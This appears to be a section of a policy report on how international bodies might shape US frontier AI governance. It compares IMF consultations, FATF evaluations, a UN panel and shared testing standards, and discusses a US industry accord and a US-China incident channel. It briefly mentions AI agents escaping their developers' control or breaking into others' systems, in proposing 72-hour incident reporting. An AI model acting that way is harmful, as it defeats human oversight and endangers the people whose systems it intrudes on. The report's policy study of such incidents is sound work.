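| Independent scrutiny | Outside evaluators | Existing testing agreements and company audits |
| Layers of safeguards | Four layers of controls and auditing | American rules on corporate accounts |
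| Incident reporting | No public authority receives reports | – |
| Sharing reports across borders | None described | – |

The accord's vocabulary comes from corporate finance. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required listed American companies to maintain internal controls, have independent directors oversee their audits and, in most cases, have outside auditors check those controls. A company lawyer could have drafted the accord from that model. The accord omits the two options that would have sent information to a government or a foreign country, and an international panel had most to add on sharing across borders. Basu's account of the text mentions no international body.

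The timing is also weak evidence. The panel published on 1 July and 21 September. A signing day chosen at random between the start of July and the end of October would have had about a one in seven chance (18 days out of 123) of falling on one of those dates or in the eight days after it. The real chance of a coincidence was higher, because the General Assembly and the planned meeting with Xi concentrated announcements in the second half of September.

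Two indirect routes remain possible, and one is through the companies. On 23 September Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Six days later their companies signed an accord that, according to Görgen, gave no public authority any incident reports. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

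The other possibility is that the White House wanted something to show in place of international rules. Trump presented the accord as proof that the industry could govern itself, a week after telling the UN to stay out. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. If this was the motive, international pressure affected American policy by encouraging the administration to do the minimum that would make foreign supervision look unnecessary. But the incidents and the company heads' appeals would have created the same need for a response, so their effect is hard to separate from that of international pressure.

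A draft of the accord written before 21 September would nearly settle the matter. If one exists, the White House and the lawyers of six companies have it. It may become public through congressional hearings, since the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold many on AI and to use subpoenas.

### The December deadlines

On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the accord. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

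The November elections came between the two announcements. Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which candidates of both parties talked about AI. The elections could explain the hurry in December, but not why the companies had already agreed to outside evaluators in September. The first deadline falls just before the new Congress meets, and the accord mentions possible future laws. After the vote, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. An administration that prefers self-regulation has good reason to show that it works before Congress starts drafting laws.

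The UN panel published nothing between its September brief and the December announcement that would explain the timing. Among international bodies, the European Commission is a more likely influence, because it was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic and can fine them. A company that expects questions from the Commission may welcome an outside auditor's report. But that would be a result of the Commission's power over companies, and it wouldn't show whether the US government listens to advice.

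## Which kinds of advice could work for frontier AI

Several writers have proposed using instruments from finance, climate policy and arms control for AI, and governments have begun to build some of them. Their record in those fields is only a rough guide to how well they would work here, because frontier AI is harder to advise on than banking or the ozone layer.

### How AI differs from finance and ozone

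A few companies hold most of the important facts about frontier AI, whereas anyone with the right instrument can measure ozone, and IMF members have to give the IMF economic data. Komaitis (2026) warns in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that governments may come to depend on the companies they want to regulate for the evidence they need to do so. An international panel is one step further from that evidence than governments are. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that industry funds much of AI research. Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms. They may know things that no outsider does, but their employers have an interest in what the panel publishes.

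AI also changes faster than reviewers can assess it. The climate panel takes six to seven years for each round of assessments, according to Oweke, and a FATF evaluation takes more than a year. Leading AI companies replace their best models within months, so assessors could easily publish findings about a model that its developer had already retired.

Government policy can be secret too. In early August the White House and the main AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration did not publish it. American campaigners have not seen the framework, so a foreign reviewer can hardly assess it.

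Market prices give little warning of danger from AI. People who lend to a government lose money if it runs into a crisis, so its bond prices give other countries some indication of the risk. An AI company's share price mostly reflects the profits that investors expect. Harm to people who have no claim on the company barely affects the price, so it could rise while the danger grows. Reports could still work through insurers or customers, but only if these groups had enough information to tell a safe developer from an unsafe one.

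Finally, each leading state fears that its own restraint would help the other. In the ozone talks, by contrast, the United States gained from every other country's cuts and lost nothing by making its own. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an early version of his order on frontier models. According to Newsday, he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

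### A yearly consultation

Nobody seems to have published a full design for an AI version of the IMF's Article IV consultation. The closest proposals borrow from financial regulators and don't involve yearly visits to individual countries. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) suggested a Geotechnology Stability Board, named after the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators to watch for threats to the whole financial system. With support from national regulators, the new board would look for weaknesses and coordinate the response to disruptions. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) applies the same branch of financial regulation to an early warning and response system for frontier AI.

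The IMF could also add AI to the visits it already makes. *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (Gundani, 2025) found that AI governance came up throughout the debates at the IMF's 2025 annual meetings. In April 2026, Tobias Adrian, a senior IMF official, advised governments to "stay at the frontier" of AI threats and be extremely proactive in their cybersecurity policies (*IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

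In an AI consultation modeled on the IMF's, a dozen engineers and lawyers might spend two weeks each year with CAISI and the AI companies. They would then present their findings to senior officials and publish a report that included the government's reply.

American officials hear and answer the IMF's advice but rarely adopt it. A visiting AI team might also repeat the mistake IMF staff made before 2008, when they deferred to regulators who had better data, because CAISI and the companies would know far more than the team. Still, the yearly reply would be useful. The American government's replies to the IMF show exactly where the two disagree, whereas it does not appear to have answered the UN panel's findings at all.

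### Mutual evaluation

The fullest case for copying the Financial Action Task Force is *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (2026) by Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of its risk group. Wagman argues that nuclear arms control is the wrong comparison because states built nuclear weapons at identifiable sites, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure all over the world. She proposes that governments start with risks they already agree on and set criteria for results, since detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Independent panels from government and industry would then assess both states and companies. Those that did well would gain trust and market access, and those that did badly would face rising costs.

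The FATF's rule on proof suits frontier AI because outsiders can see little of the field. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that a country counts as compliant only if it can prove its compliance to the other members. Under a similar rule for AI, the American government would have to show that it knows what goes on inside a laboratory, so reviewers would not have to find out for themselves. It would get a poor grade if it kept its review framework secret.

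Var Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, notes that the FATF grew from a G7 project in 1989 into a body of 40 members, including China. Shankar suggests that national AI safety institutes could cooperate as countries' financial intelligence units, which collect reports of suspicious payments, already do. Shankar is less sure that the FATF's lists of risky countries would work for AI. Governments could cut those countries off from advanced models, or from the cloud services that run them, but the G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, also expect that countries with weak oversight may one day lose access to powerful AI.

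This penalty would rely on the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is, just as the FATF's lists rely on American banks. A list could scare Norland but not the United States, and China would be only partly exposed because it makes some of its own chips. Without the penalty, a mutual evaluation leaves a bad grade on the record. In the company-ownership case, supporters of reform could quote that grade for fifteen years, but it did not stop a new administration from undoing the reform.

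### A panel that publishes quickly

Eurasia Group also proposed a UN scientific panel on AI in 2023, and the UN now has one. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's working methods and more say over its members, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The panel can issue short briefs between its yearly reports, though these get less scientific scrutiny. Its September brief came out about two months after the last of the OpenAI incidents it covered.

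The ozone assessment was influential partly because it was fast, but also because companies could check its findings. DuPont changed its position after its own scientists had run similar models. The AI panel's briefs so far contain little that a company could check in this way. If the panel published a test for the behaviour it warned about, researchers at OpenAI or DeepSeek could run it on models that no outsider has seen and take the results to their managers.

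Publishing faster also means revising more often. American support for controls on CFCs weakened when the estimates of ozone loss fell in the early 1980s. An opponent of AI regulation could exploit a single hasty brief that the panel later had to correct.

### Shared tests and standards

The Group of Scientific Experts is the best precedent for technical cooperation between rivals. American and Soviet specialists worked out how to detect nuclear tests without having to agree on whether to ban the tests. In Paris on 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies promised similar cooperation on AI. Under Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they will develop common testing methods, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and build a public store of test materials. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, xAI, the United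 States and China did not.

There are several ideas about who should run the tests:

- Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants an international agency like the UN's nuclear watchdog, which would set safeguards, inspect developers and help other countries benefit from AI.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called at the G7 summit in June for a standards body that the United States would lead in cooperation with other democracies, as Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) relates. By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
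- Komaitis prefers a network of separate testers, similar to the organisations that look after the internet's technical standards and addresses.

The United States would be most likely to adopt advice from a body led from Washington, because Americans would have helped to write it. Congress could easily use the OECD's definition of AI for the same reason. China, however, would be least likely to adopt advice from such a body.

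Frontier AI is harder to monitor from abroad than nuclear testing. Earthquake stations can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but nothing similar exists for a model in a foreign data centre. International proposals depend on tools such as chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of them is good enough yet for governments to rely on. Testers can at least examine models that anyone may download, as CAISI did when it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro without needing Beijing's help.

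### One recommendation through all four

An international body could recommend that a company be required to tell its own government within 72 hours if its AI agent escapes its control or breaks into somebody else's systems. That government would then have to send a standard summary to other governments that might be affected. The time limit comes from an Indian research organisation's report, described in Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). The US Congress chose the same limit in a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure.

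Pooling reports helps because serious incidents are rare. Imagine four American and two Chinese companies that each have one such incident a year on average. A new training method then doubles the rate everywhere. The table shows how likely it is that chance alone would produce the doubled number or more:

| Who sees the reports | Usual number | Number after the change | Chance of this many or more without any change |
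|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 1 | 2 | 26% |
| Chinese government | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| American government | 4 | 8 | 5% |
| Both governments | 6 | 12 | 2% |

A company that had two incidents would probably put them down to bad luck. A national register gives the United States most of what it can learn from incidents, and sharing with China adds a little more. China gains more from sharing because it has fewer companies to learn from. The United States therefore has less reason to share than China does, and an incident report may also reveal what its newest models can do.

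The recommendation would have users in both countries. In the United States, CAISI would get data that companies now provide only voluntarily. According to EY (2026), a draft bill released in June by a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives also includes mandatory incident reporting, along with audits and whistleblower protection. Its sponsors could cite an international standard in hearings, though companies afraid of lawsuits and officials afraid of telling China too much would cite it as a warning. In China, the natural user is the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which since November 2025 has required network operators to report serious security incidents within hours. It could use the standard privately to extend its own rules to AI agents.

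The instruments differ more in who writes the text, how long adoption takes and how a later government could reverse it:

| Instrument | Who would draft the text | Speed of the closest case | How a government could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly consultation | Visiting staff, after hearing the government's plans | Data on short-term lending: about 5 years from the IMF's advice to the first collection | An agency withdraws its reporting rule |
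| Mutual evaluation | Member governments write the standard, and assessors from other countries apply it | Company ownership: 14½ years from the first bad grade to a law, and 3 more to the first reports | Ministers exempt most companies |
| Scientific panel | Independent experts, as one option among several | Ozone: just over 2 years from the scientists' review meeting to a treaty | Officials stop citing the panel |
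| Shared standards | Specialists from companies and testing centres | OECD definition: about 19 months from adoption to an American law | Legislators use a different text, or companies report less |

If all four started in January 2027, a shared standard could reach American law in the summer of 2028, while the first reports under a mutual evaluation would arrive in 2044. These dates are optimistic because they are based on the successful cases, and most of the advice in the other cases led to nothing. A standard that is adopted quickly may still not last. The June draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) went back to wording from Congress's 2018 definition of AI instead of the OECD's.

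### The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China have meanwhile adopted a version of the recommendation by themselves. After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The UN panel had suggested sharing incident reports across borders only four days earlier, too late to have started the idea. American and Chinese economic officials had already discussed early warnings in New York before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported talks on AI within the two countries' trade consultations on the day the panel published its brief.

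The agreement leaves most practical questions open. Trump said during the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the Reuters story in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the two sides had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

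An international body could help here without any leverage. Both governments have to use the same definition of a serious incident for the channel to work, and neither gains by having a different one. The body could draft the definition and the form, then run trial alerts with invented incidents, as the Group of Scientific Experts tested its methods on real earthquakes. Trials would matter because a channel is useless if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

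A text can also be useful after governments have ignored it. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on telling neighbouring countries about nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Negotiators were able to start from the guidelines, and five months after the accident the agency's members adopted a binding convention on early notification, which both superpowers joined. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules for AI may be possible only in a crisis. If so, advisers should have a tested reporting form ready beforehand. Chernobyl was far worse than anything AI agents have done so far, so governments may not act as quickly on AI.

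### Choices for the adviser

An adviser has to decide whether to speak in private or in public. Private talks have the longer record in Beijing, while Americans have made more use of findings they could quote in public. Publication alone is not enough, since the Atlantic Council commentary on IMF surveillance finds that even the IMF's candid reports rarely get the recognition they deserve. A fixed timetable might combine the two approaches. Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a set period, commonly 90 days. An adviser that did the same with governments would give officials time to act, and its staff could not offer to stay silent in return for goodwill. Britain is trying a more open version of peer review. According to RUSI's *Opening the Door*, it is the first country to let outside researchers take part in its FATF evaluation,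 due in 2027.

Narrow advice has a better record than broad advice. The OECD's definition and the request for data on short-term lending each involved one step that a single bill or agency could complete. By contrast, when the Human Rights Council gave the United States 347 recommendations in one review, it got mostly promises to continue existing policies. But narrow advice is also easy to make trivial, as Downs and colleagues warned about treaties. Incident reporting is narrow but not trivial, because it gives a rival information that a company would rather keep.

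Publicly naming a state can work if the state cares who is naming it. American ratings on human trafficking seem to have moved other governments, but after the IMF tried to label China's currency, there was a long gap in its reviews of the country. A grade is easier to accept when everyone faces the same test, and the Institute for Financial Integrity (2026) presents the FATF's evaluations this way, as technical and apolitical. For AI, an international body could also name the model instead of the state. Publishing results for one American and one Chinese model on the same test would embarrass two companies, and neither government would have to defend its national record. This might not help much, since both governments treat their leading companies as national assets.

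Experts also have to choose between a text that every government approves and one that records disagreement. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which commits them to the text but also lets them cut what they dislike. A unanimity rule for AI would give each of the two leading states a veto over any sentence about its own companies. The UN's AI panel has avoided this by giving governments no say in its text. It could also publish the range of its members' estimates for each risk, including those of dissenters.

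### The case that only leverage counts

Many people who work on AI policy think choices like these hardly matter. Brookings argues that if companies can choose whether to comply, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard", and that the FATF and banking rules worked because somebody enforced them. Just Security argues that Anthropic made the right choice with a project that let operators of critical infrastructure prepare their defences before attackers could use a powerful new model, but that the government had to rely on the company's goodwill. Even Wagman, who wants to build on expert review, thinks such review needs consequences.

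The sceptics point to three main sources of leverage. First, the EU can set conditions for access to its market. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Henna Virkkunen said that developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, and that the EU plans to expand its own testing capacity by 2027. Second, courts can make companies pay for harm, and the Paris signatories agreed that the law should settle who is responsible when harm crosses borders. Third, middle powers could develop their own frontier models. Uppsala University (2026) proposes that "bridge powers" pool computing power, energy, talent and data, so that they depend less on whichever states control the best systems. According to Epoch AI, countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the AI computing power installed since 2022. That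 is more than China has, but it is spread over many countries, and American companies own some of it.

The sceptics are right about advice that demands a large sacrifice. No panel is likely to persuade Washington to hold back a model for six months while Chinese companies catch up, unless China does the same and Washington can verify it. But leverage has not worked well against the United States either. The G7 gave way on the global minimum tax once Congress threatened to tax foreign investors, and a European ban on a leading American model could provoke a similar threat.

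International advice can also give lawmakers and courts something to enforce. The EU took much of its legal definition of AI from the OECD, and an American court relied on the UN climate panel's science when it upheld the finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. A judge deciding whether an AI company was careless will want to know what careful companies do, and a published standard is one of the easiest ways to find out.

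Incident reporting shows how the two could work together. The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models on the European market to report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. If the Commission used an international form, American companies would have to fill it in anyway. CAISI could then ask for a copy, which would take the companies almost no extra work, and Congress would be less willing to accept the European Commission knowing more about American AI failures than the American government does.
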